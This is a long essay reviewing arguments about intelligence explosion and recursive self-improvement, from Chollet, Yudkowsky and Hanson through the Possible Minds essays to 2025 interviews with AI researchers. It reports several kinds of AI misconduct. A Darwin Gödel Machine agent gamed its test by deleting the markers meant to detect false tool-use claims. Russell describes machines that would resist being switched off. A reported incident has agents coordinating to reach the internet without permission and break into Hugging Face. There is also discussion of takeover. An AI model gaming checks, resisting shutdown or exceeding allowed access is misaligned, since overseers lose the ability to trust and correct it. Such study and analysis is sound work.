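François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had helped to found.

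Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned no writing and met few hard problems, and people with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. On his view, "general" intelligence does not exist, and people are specialised in being human.

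Yudkowsky answered the theorem with coins. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73 percent chance does as well as possible with a coin biased in exactly that way, and badly with most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2),

so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses the rule does about as well as the forecaster who knew the bias from the start, and it can handle any other bias too. A person is more general still. Shown heads and tails in strict alternation, a person soon guesses the next toss, while Laplace's rule stays near one half. None of them beats chance over every possible sequence, because nearly all possible sequences have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so some minds can be much more general than others in practice.

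Yudkowsky replied to the point about geniuses that all human brains are built in nearly the same way. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but this doesn't show that humans can't.

His strongest example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. It needed experience, as Chollet would insist, but far less time than a culture does. This refutes the idea that no single system can outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. But Go is unusually easy to learn from experience, because the rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games, and every game ends with a clear result. A machine testing whether a drug works in people would have to wait for the results of human trials. A weaker form of Chollet's objection therefore still holds,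 that the surroundings limit how fast a mind can improve.

### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's other objection was that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces computers and the internet, which speed up science. Yet he said in an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that science uses exponentially more people and money while making roughly steady progress. He relied on work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. If progress were exponential, the rated significance per decade should have risen sharply, but it was flat.

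He attributed this to friction: the first people in a field make the easy discoveries, later ones must study longer to reach the frontier, and larger groups spend more of their time coordinating. When one bottleneck is removed, another takes its place. He said this was an intuition drawn from science, not a proof.

Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks because people find ways around shortages. That refutes Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but not his claim about science. Yudkowsky largely agreed with him about recent science, and blamed its slowness on bureaucracy and on human brains, which have to learn everything from scratch in each generation, whereas a machine could copy what an earlier one knew.

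The two men were also measuring different things. Experts who rate discoveries have no fixed unit of significance. If they tend to rate each doubling of what people can do as equally important, exponential growth would appear as steady progress in their ratings, as it would on Chalmers's logarithmic scale. Chollet's evidence is stronger for the claim that each step takes more effort than the last than for the claim that the steps are small.

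For AI, the question is whether the effort can grow fast enough to keep up. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would absorb most of any gain. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, without faster experiments in the physical world, AI might progress only fifty times faster. Even a tenth of that speedup would be a very large change. The sceptics of 2026 have named more specific bottlenecks. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to data and compute, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Chollet has never denied that machines can improve themselves. His own laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build a system that does so through experience, The Decoder reports.

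### One machine or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that AI would speed up growth enormously but doubted that the speed-up would happen inside one system. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and debated in person in 2011. The exchange fills much of a 730-page e-book. Haggstrom (2013) describes its core topic as the likelihood of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI system might go from surpassing people to being able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

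Hanson saw AI as another industrial revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the idea with an example: gears led to steam engines, which led to railways, and different people made each advance over decades or centuries. Any one innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. An AI system that improved itself would therefore add a little to a vast stock of improvements, most of them made by people and other machines, and it would have to buy or copy those like everyone else.

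Hanson's scenario is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. In a later statement of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, and then to double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. The practical difference is who holds power. If improvement spreads across an economy, rivals can keep one another in check and people have some chance to react, whereas if it is concentrated, the first system to take off might determine the outcome alone. In Econlib (2013), an economist agreed with Hanson about the spread but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

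Yudkowsky replied that crowds of people combine badly, so a system does not need a thousand times the brainpower of one person to beat a thousand people. In one chess match, the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. The example is weaker against Hanson than it looks, because thousands of people agreeing on a single move get little from their numbers, whereas firms in an economy specialise and trade. Nobody designs a chip, builds the factory and mines the materials alone. Hanson's view therefore depends on AI systems continuing to need what others make, and Yudkowsky's becomes more plausible as they need less of it.

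### What counts as the "self", and who judges the improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 17 November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. When an AI company's models write most of its code, the thing that improves includes the company's engineers, tests and computers. Something also has to be able to correct the signal used to select improvements when that signal is misleading. Salvaggio attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to training on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and argues that these gains don't show that models can judge their own research.

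He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. Today's agents are many copies with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. Recursive improvement would need more variety than they produce.

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this when he told Chollet that it makes little difference whether one agent or a hundred do the improving, if from the outside they behave like a single agent with a goal. Good's argument didn't need a clear boundary around the machine either. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing copies of itself because the rules of Go determine who wins, but AI research has no equivalent way to judge results. Two designs for self-improving programs show what happens when programs use a proof or a test to judge changes.

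The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first, the Gödel machine, in 2003. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and its goal, which takes the form of a score to maximise. Before it changes a line, it must prove that

expected score if it makes the change now > expected score if it leaves the program alone and keeps searching.

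The machine rewrites itself only after it finds such a proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of it, including the proof searcher. So if the axioms are true, every change is an improvement. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore reject helpful changes if it can't prove they would help, and for a complicated program in a messy world, that is probably nearly all of them. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented one. A proof also doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. For example, if the machine were given Samuel's program with the sign reversed, it could prove that its changes made it better at losing.

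The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of requiring a proof that they help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent built around a language model. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it study its own failures and edit its own code, and then tests the new version on programming problems. The system archives versions that still work, even when they score worse than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a good one several steps later. This supplies some of the variety that Salvaggio finds missing.

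After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. The improved agents also did better when the researchers swapped in other language models.

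One comparison bears on Good's argument. When the researchers kept the agent that made the edits fixed, so that later versions could not use their gains to make better edits, the SWE-bench score reached only 39 percent. Getting better at coding apparently made the system better at improving itself. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, the score reached 23 percent.

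These gains are far from an explosion. The language model never changed, so the agents could only make better use of its existing ability, and people had written the procedure for choosing parents and running the tests. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers also assumed that agents that are better at the benchmark are better at improving themselves, an assumption much like the proportionality thesis. An agent can also fool a test more easily than a proof. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

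## Possible Minds: twenty-five thinkers answer Wiener (2019)

John Brockman, a literary agent for scientists, first met the founders of cybernetics in 1965, but by the 1980s AI bored him. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, revived his interest. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Brockman (2019) recalls hosting a dinner in London for DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in April 2016 and a meeting in Connecticut that September. At the meeting, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld said Wiener's worries were "all coming around again" and suggested that they rewrite Wiener's book.

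*Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collects 25 essays. Brockman asked the contributors how well Wiener's concerns in *The Human Use of Human Beings* had held up, now that machines could learn without a person marking each answer. AlphaGo, which he called "self-improving", adjusted the weights in a design that people had fixed, much as Samuel's checkers program had. The book is therefore mostly about learning machines, and only some contributors take up Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Some saw a mortal danger, some doubted it, and others thought people were worrying about the wrong thing.

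### Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark on the danger

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener. People in AI give machines objectives and then make the machines better at reaching them. Russell worries that the better this works, the more dangerous it becomes. A weak machine with a slightly wrong objective is a nuisance. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars in San Francisco that stall because of a plastic bag, since their programmers told them to avoid moving objects. A machine that plans further ahead than people can is more likely to reach its objective, including any part that its makers got wrong.

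Such a machine might also resist correction. In his essay, Russell warns that the machine's motivation to preserve itself "may be insuperable". A machine could have this motivation without a survival instinct. For example, if its only objective is to keep a hospital pharmacy stocked and someone switches it off at noon, the shelves may be empty by evening, so staying on serves the objective.

In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people can seldom specify an objective completely. He proposes machines that are uncertain what the true objective is. For example, a household robot is considering repainting the living room while its owner is out. It puts a 60 percent chance on the owner being pleased, which it values at 10, and a 40 percent chance on the owner being upset, which it values at −20. Its options are worth:

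- paint without asking: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2
- do nothing: 0
- ask, and drop the plan if the owner objects: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask, whereas one that was certain would gain nothing by asking. The unsure robot also has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because an owner who reaches for the switch is telling it that its plan is bad.

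The calculation assumes that owners know what is good for them, and that the robot can learn from what people do. In a 2015 essay for Brockman's website, Edge, Russell imagined a robot that watches its owner make coffee and learns that the owner values coffee, without wanting any itself. He conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. Another contributor, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, said at a later conference that a superintelligent system would also have to realise that people may want a cure for cancer even though they have not found one, according to Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*.

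Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, went further than Russell. He thought continued progress in AI could set off "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". In a review of the book, *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, Selinger (2019) quotes him calling the usual debate about jobs and biased algorithms "stunningly parochial". Tallinn's main fear was environmental. Computers don't need breathable air or farmland, so a superintelligent AI might make the planet uninhabitable for living things as a side effect of its own projects. This explains how bad the outcome could be if such a machine had the wrong objective, but how likely that is depends on Russell's argument.

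Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, worried that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out its owner's goals whatever they were. He compared such a machine to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, "lacking a moral compass". Solving the technical problem of obedience could therefore make the political problem worse. In Anthony's *Smarter than us*, a newspaper profile, Tegmark recalls weeping outside London's Science Museum when it struck him that each time people had understood some aspect of themselves, they had made it obsolete. In his essay, he asks people to aspire to more than making themselves obsolete, and to work out what could go wrong with AI before it does.

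### Pinker's reply, and where he and Russell differ

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans reason and also want to dominate their rivals, because natural selection gave them both traits. People could design a machine that has the ability to reason but no desire to dominate.

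He also argues that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge about some kind of problem, and not a single quantity that a machine could have in unlimited amounts. Gaining that knowledge requires testing explanations against the world, which takes time however fast the processor runs. Like Chollet's similar objection to an intelligence explosion, this argument makes an overnight leap to omniscience very unlikely, but a machine could be dangerous long before it was omniscient.

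Pinker and Russell agree about the will to dominate more than Pinker's essay suggests. In a New York Times article reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), Russell also dismissed the Hollywood robot that comes to hate humans, and said machines have only the objectives people give them. He still expected superhuman machine intelligence to be "the biggest event in human history". In slides for a talk, Russell asked whether gorillas are glad that they created humans. People can endanger gorillas without hating them, and do so mainly because they want the gorillas' land.

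The contributors disagree about whether an intelligent machine could pursue a foolish goal. Pinker calls the standard examples "self-refuting". In one, an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole universe into paper clips, so it must be brilliant enough to transmute elements yet too stupid to understand the request. Pinker thinks intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

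But Pinker had just argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand what people want without wanting to do it, just as swindlers often understand their victims very well. Pinker's argument is stronger if engineers can make "do what the speaker means" the machine's goal. Large language models have made this more plausible, since they usually grasp what someone means by a loosely worded request. The agent that cheated its test in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment shows that success is still not guaranteed.

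Pinker's other answer is that nobody would give an AI control of the world without testing it. He says that engineers in rich countries test everything, and that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their twentieth-century peaks. This is strong evidence that societies can learn to handle dangerous technology. But by his own account, they learned from accident statistics. Those statistics came from many accidents, each of which left nearly everyone alive to learn from it, whereas Russell fears a machine whose first serious failure can't be undone.

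Pinker could reply that engineers develop AI in small steps, so weaker systems will fail first and less badly. I think this is his best defence, but it holds only while each step is small and slow enough for people to learn from it. Recursive self-improvement could make the steps too large or too fast.

Finally, Pinker argues that an AI could not seize power even if it tried. Without human help it would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because people would have to build its processors and robots. He advises against building an all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off. His argument rules out a sudden coup by a machine in a laboratory, but it is much weaker against a gradual handover of control.

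Pinker trusted laws and norms to prevent this. He pointed out that Europeans burned heretics in the age of quills and inkwells, while today's most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Selinger called this optimism "Pollyannaish" and replied that people disagree about how to respond rationally to a technology, as they do over police use of facial recognition. Pinker's examples show that technology alone doesn't produce tyranny, but they give little indication of what a tyrant could do with better technology.

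### What Lloyd, Pearl and Gopnik thought machines lacked

In *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd argues from Wiener's own record that people should take predictions of a technological singularity "with a grain of salt". He notes that Wiener expected artificial limbs wired to the wearer's nerves to arrive soon, but that they were still at a very early stage seventy years later. Wiener also failed to foresee how powerful digital computers would become. But that second mistake was an underestimate, so his record is equally a reason for sceptics to be cautious.

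Lloyd accepted that computers would match the brain's raw processing power within a few decades, but he doubted that their software would keep up, and joked that Microsoft Word had been in decline since 1995. Some people feared that computers would rapidly reach superhuman ability by designing their own software. Lloyd thought machine learning suggested the opposite, because computers learn from many examples, often with teachers, and he considered their education as hard and slow as a teenager's. This comparison does not account for Yudkowsky's point that machines, unlike teenagers, can copy what earlier ones learned.

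The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more technical objection in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), where he said that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". A system that finds patterns in data can learn which things tend to occur together, but not what would happen if someone intervened.

Take a barometer. Suppose storms come on 20 percent of all days, but on 80 percent of days when the needle is low. In Pearl's notation,

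P(storm | low needle) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(low needle)) = 0.2,

where "do" means that someone has pushed the needle down by hand. Pushing it doesn't bring a storm. A system that has only watched barometers can't tell the two cases apart without some assumption about what causes what. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, concludes that such systems cannot be the basis for strong AI.

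The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to machines that just observe. A machine that can push the needle and then check the sky can learn whether moving the needle changes the weather. Even Samuel's program made its own moves and observed the results.

In his essay, Pearl also complains that when deep learning goes wrong, "you don't have a clue" what to fix. This is a concern for self-improving AI because engineers who can't find a fault in one system may let it pass into the next.

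Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thought programmers could learn from children. In her conference talk, she said that a young brain starts out very flexible and inefficient, with many local connections, and later becomes efficient but much less flexible. She saw a general relationship between having a childhood and being intelligent. If she is right, a system that always pursues the quickest gain may miss the best ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine benefited from keeping weaker versions, which gives her view some support and suggests that engineers can build in some of this flexibility. That is consistent with the physicist Frank Wilczek's essay, which argues that natural intelligence's advantages over machines are substantial but probably temporary.

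### Dennett and Deutsch on tools, colleagues and disobedience

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the immediate danger was that people would mistake tools for minds. *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) discusses Wiener's remark that the machines are "helpless by themselves", which Dennett took to mean that they are not agents, because reasons cannot move them. Yet companies give them humanlike touches, which he called false advertising, and people trust them with life-or-death decisions.

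People also come to depend on their tools. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates ate so much fruit that they lost the ability. Dennett thought human skills would decline in a similar way long before anyone built a superintelligence, as map-reading already had.

Dennett wanted the law to license people who operate powerful AI systems, as it licenses pharmacists. To qualify, an operator would have to find a system's weaknesses and gaps, in a kind of reversed Turing test that examines the human judge. He didn't want anyone to build artificial colleagues, because a colleague has to take responsibility. Punishment would do little to deter a machine that can restore itself from a backup, so the machine cannot make a credible promise. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019) calls this firm position surprising, because Dennett had once seemed to treat agency as partly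 a matter of how one chooses to explain behaviour.

David Chalmers debated Dennett before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn in March 2019. He liked the idea of AI as an adviser but doubted it would stay in that role. Tesla's navigation software at first showed drivers a route, and then the company added a button that let the car follow it. Chalmers expected the same to happen in finance, science and war, because a human in the loop would be too slow. AI companies now sell agents, which favours Chalmers's view. Dennett's advice may still have been good, though companies have not followed it so far.

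In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) wanted a machine that could think, rather than a tool. He defined thinking as creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. A chess program improves by searching only for moves that lead to a fixed goal, whereas a machine that could think might choose to lose, or get bored and invent another game. He therefore considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) almost the opposite of existing AI, and expected that training a program to meet a testable objective would never produce it.

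In his view, such a machine would be a person, and forcing it to obey would be slavery. He expected some enslaved AGIs to rebel, as human slaves have. He thought people could avoid this by giving AGIs full rights and bringing them up as members of an open society.

Here Deutsch disagrees with Russell, who wants machines whose purpose is to serve human preferences. Deutsch's plan relies on AGIs responding to a decent upbringing much as children do. Pinker's point about evolution is a problem for that assumption, because a machine without an evolved urge to dominate would also lack any evolved fondness for people.

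Deutsch also offered an argument from prehistory that bears on Good's. For hundreds of thousands of years, human ancestors could think but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. The ability to improve things doesn't guarantee improvement. The example is less reassuring about AI, since companies fund and reward improvement.

He called it a fallacy to think that faster hardware would make AGIs uniquely dangerous, since the same technology would speed up human thought. Any universal computer can in principle run any computation that another can, so a human brain with enough time and memory could think whatever an AGI can. But people would have to get the extra speed in time, and Lloyd's example of artificial limbs shows that engineers have been slow to learn how to connect nerves to machines.

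### Hillis and Dyson on systems already out of control

W. Daniel Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, thought that superintelligences with their own goals already existed, in the form of companies and states. In his conference talk *Emergences* (Hillis, 2019), he observed that a company doesn't do quite what its founders, shareholders, staff or customers want. Nobody at Facebook decided to promote conspiracy theories, he said, but its business model had that effect. Information technology makes such organisations stronger. Employees could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but now software often prevents this. Companies also use their wealth to develop AI, which makes them richer still.

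Hillis explained the loss of control with Ashby's law of requisite variety. As he put it, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A chief executive has far fewer than a large company does. But control doesn't require matching every detail, since a driver decides where the car goes even though they can't follow what each part of the engine is doing.

Gopnik replied that when industrialisation brought modern companies and nation states, people became healthier and had fewer accidents. Hillis agreed that people still had influence, but thought the balance of power was shifting away from them. He suggested learning to control companies first, as practice for controlling AI, which he still considered a real danger. Hillis (2015) had already predicted in *I Think, Therefore AI* that thinking machines would build machines smarter than themselves.

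Selinger thought the book as a whole neglected corporate power. He cited the writer Ted Chiang, who argues that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because their own companies behave that way. That may explain why the fear appeals to them, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since such companies might well build an AI that behaves as they do.

The historian George Dyson thought that control could disappear without anyone noticing. In *The Third Law*, published by Edge, he imagines a traffic map that drivers can use in return for reporting their speed and position. Drivers change their routes in response to the map, which then updates to show the new traffic. The system has no central controller, and the only complete model of it is the system itself.

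Long Now's *Essays by George Church and George Dyson from John Brockman's New Book* reproduces Dyson's third law of AI, which holds that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Dyson pointed out that people can build things they don't understand, which weakens any comfort the law might give those who think nobody can build a superhuman machine before understanding intelligence. Neural networks are a good example. The law is a conjecture, though, and partial understanding may be enough to control a system. The company that runs a traffic map, for example, can still change it or switch it off.

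### Kahneman's objection, and three claims in 2026

In a short comment to the conference, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he was puzzled to hear so much about what AI "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and changing rapidly. He wrote that such statements were trivial if they referred to the present and "undefended" if they referred to the next thirty years. He recalled his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel saying in the 1950s that computers would never understand language, then immediately explaining that by "never" he meant at least fifty years.

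Kahneman also reminded the debunkers that two brilliant people had once helped bring on an "AI Winter" by proving what a one-layer perceptron could not do. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to networks with more layers. His reminder is especially relevant to Pearl, whose argument was also sound but concerned one kind of machine. It doesn't weaken arguments that would hold at any level of ability, such as Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation.

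Even those who believed human-level AI was coming expected a long wait. Chalmers told the Brooklyn audience that it would not arrive within twenty years. According to a newspaper review quoted in Mind Matters' *Possible Minds?*, several of the book's contributors expected AI to match the human brain in two to four decades. Those dates are still in the future, but some of the book's claims about machines can already be checked.

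Pinker wrote that AI could handle only problems in which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". That is no longer true. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours on software tasks, and nobody can do a task that long without breaking it into steps. Pinker's claim that AI needed an immediate and precise measure of success has held up better, because AI systems still improve most reliably where a machine can check the answers.

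Pearl and Mackenzie predicted in the Wall Street Journal that combining data with causal reasoning would produce systems that plan actions they have never seen, apply what they learned to new situations, and explain themselves in terms of cause and effect. AI agents now do all of these to a considerable degree, but they acquired the abilities mostly through large-scale training, without the causal models Pearl thought they would need to guide them. They may have picked up causal knowledge from text, which is full of people's experiments and explanations. In that case, Pearl's mathematics would still hold, but he would have been wrong about how AI would gain these abilities.

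Lloyd's claim that computers would not rapidly bootstrap themselves matters most for self-improvement, and it has held so far. AI systems help build their successors, and METR estimates that this has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, which is a large effect but not an explosion. Lloyd's reason has held up less well. He expected machines to learn slowly, whereas people now cite compute and research judgement as the limits.

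## Interviews with 25 AI researchers (2025)

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about self-improving AI. Eleven of them worked or had worked at frontier companies, whereas few of the contributors to *Possible Minds* worked on the most capable AI systems of their day. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that 20 of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and that only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

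Of the 25 researchers, 20 feared automated AI research and 16 voiced doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would become explosive, so at least 11 held both views. These views are compatible, because research that ran only a few times faster would still leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

### Who took part and how Field counted the answers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight came from workshops on related topics at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts, many of them from a training programme in alignment research, or through earlier interviewees. Field had asked those interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies,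 four used to work at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Five of the nine academics were PhD students.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because someone who thinks self-improving AI is nonsense is less likely to write papers about it or to spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

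Field read the transcripts and labelled the recurring themes, and no second reader checked the labels. To sort people into categories, such as those for and against fixed limits, the team gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time. They asked it to extract supporting quotations and let it mark a position as unclear. Claude's maker, Anthropic, employed some of the researchers in the study. The conversations were fairly open, so if Field found a worry in six transcripts, some of the other 19 researchers may have shared it without mentioning it.

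### From assistant to autonomous developer

Seventeen researchers described roughly the same path. At first, AI tools speed up people's work and people check the results. One company researcher expected such tools to make coding five times faster. Next, AI systems handle parts of a project by themselves while people choose the direction. In the last stage, a system runs the whole research cycle, from choosing an experiment to interpreting the result and choosing the next one. A professor from China expected people to be the bottleneck by then, and thought companies would try to remove them "by all means".

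Another company researcher thought that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Earlier interviews partly support this. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for the research group Epoch AI. They said that coming up with ideas was vital but relatively quick, and that writing and debugging the code to test them took much longer. All eight expected engineering work of this kind to drive automation over the next five years.

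They disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Four expected assistants that would be helpful but could fully automate few tasks. The remaining two expected only a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound.

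On engineering, the two optimists now look closest to the truth, though the change took two years instead of five. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that staff at leading AI companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Fortune (2026). If so, the leading companies are in the second stage of the path. Their progress through it is weaker evidence about the third stage, where AI systems would also have to do the quick but vital part of the work.

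One of Field's company researchers disliked the "all or nothing" picture, in which self-improvement does not exist today and then one day somebody gets it working. The researcher expected a gradual change that people could watch as it happened.

### Compute, data and research judgement

The researchers disagreed about whether AI could match human researchers without a breakthrough. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay on the interviews, reports that 21 of them addressed the question. Twelve expected existing trends in scaling, roughly the use of ever more compute and data, to continue until AI reached that level. Others thought it would take a breakthrough, for instance in memory or creativity.

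Researchers discussed compute as a limit in 11 interviews. Some saw the shortage as an engineering problem that companies would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. An earlier study gives a sense of how much this limit might matter. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former company researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much mental labour. These researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI would progress only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still take time to run.

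Smaller experiments would help only up to a point. One of the five noted that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3, but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have wrongly abandoned it. Still, a twentyfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into six months.

Five of Field's interviews mentioned data. One company researcher saw no other obvious limit, but thought data "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement.

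Research judgement was the obstacle that divided people most. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ideas.

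Poor judgement also makes a shortage of compute worse. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, one of which would halve the cost of training, and enough compute to test ten. If it picks at random, it has a 10 percent chance of finding the good one. A researcher who could narrow the list to 20, with the good idea still on it, would raise the chance to 50 percent. Without that researcher, the company would need five times as much compute to have the same chance.

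A professor on the optimistic side described AI research as a "humongous search" through the choices that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. This is plausible for improving an existing design, but a search can only find the best of the options it covers, and the student's point was that the most valuable ideas may not be among them. A company researcher thought human time would stop holding research back once a model could rank its own answers. There has been some progress on this since the interviews. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes outperformed human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing among ideas already written down is only part of research judgement, but it is the part that those two researchers thought AI lacked.

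### Whether companies would release such a system

Field and colleagues give two different counts of how many researchers expected companies to keep these systems to themselves. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve them for internal use. According to the body of the paper, only 20 gave a clear answer: ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. Even counting the mixed answers with the ten gives only 16, one short of the abstract's figure. The more cautious figure is ten of the 20 who answered clearly.

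Those who expected secrecy most often cited competition, since releasing such a system would also speed up a company's rivals. They also thought companies would want the compute for themselves. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose out by selling that compute for less than $1 million. Field uses the term "incentive flip" for the point at which internal use becomes more valuable than sales.

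A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, since AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. But one PhD student expected companies to keep their best model to themselves and earn revenue by selling cheaper models trained to imitate it.

Secrecy matters because a system can affect people who don't know it exists. Chan and colleagues describe an incident, which Field dates to July 2026, involving about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents. The agents were supposed to complete separate tests of their hacking skills, but they coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

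### The risks they named

The most common worry, in 18 transcripts, was that automated AI research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner. A nonprofit researcher said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 transcripts, Field found a closely related fear that AI would improve faster than people could understand it, control it or make rules for it. The essay calls this "adaptation lag."

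Suppose AI will make a certain kind of virus easy to design in six years, and building enough vaccine factories takes four. The factories would open two years before anyone needs them. But if AI research becomes three times as fast and construction doesn't speed up, the virus will be easy to design in two years, and the factories will open two years too late. Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain why AI may not speed up attack and defence equally. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each patient.

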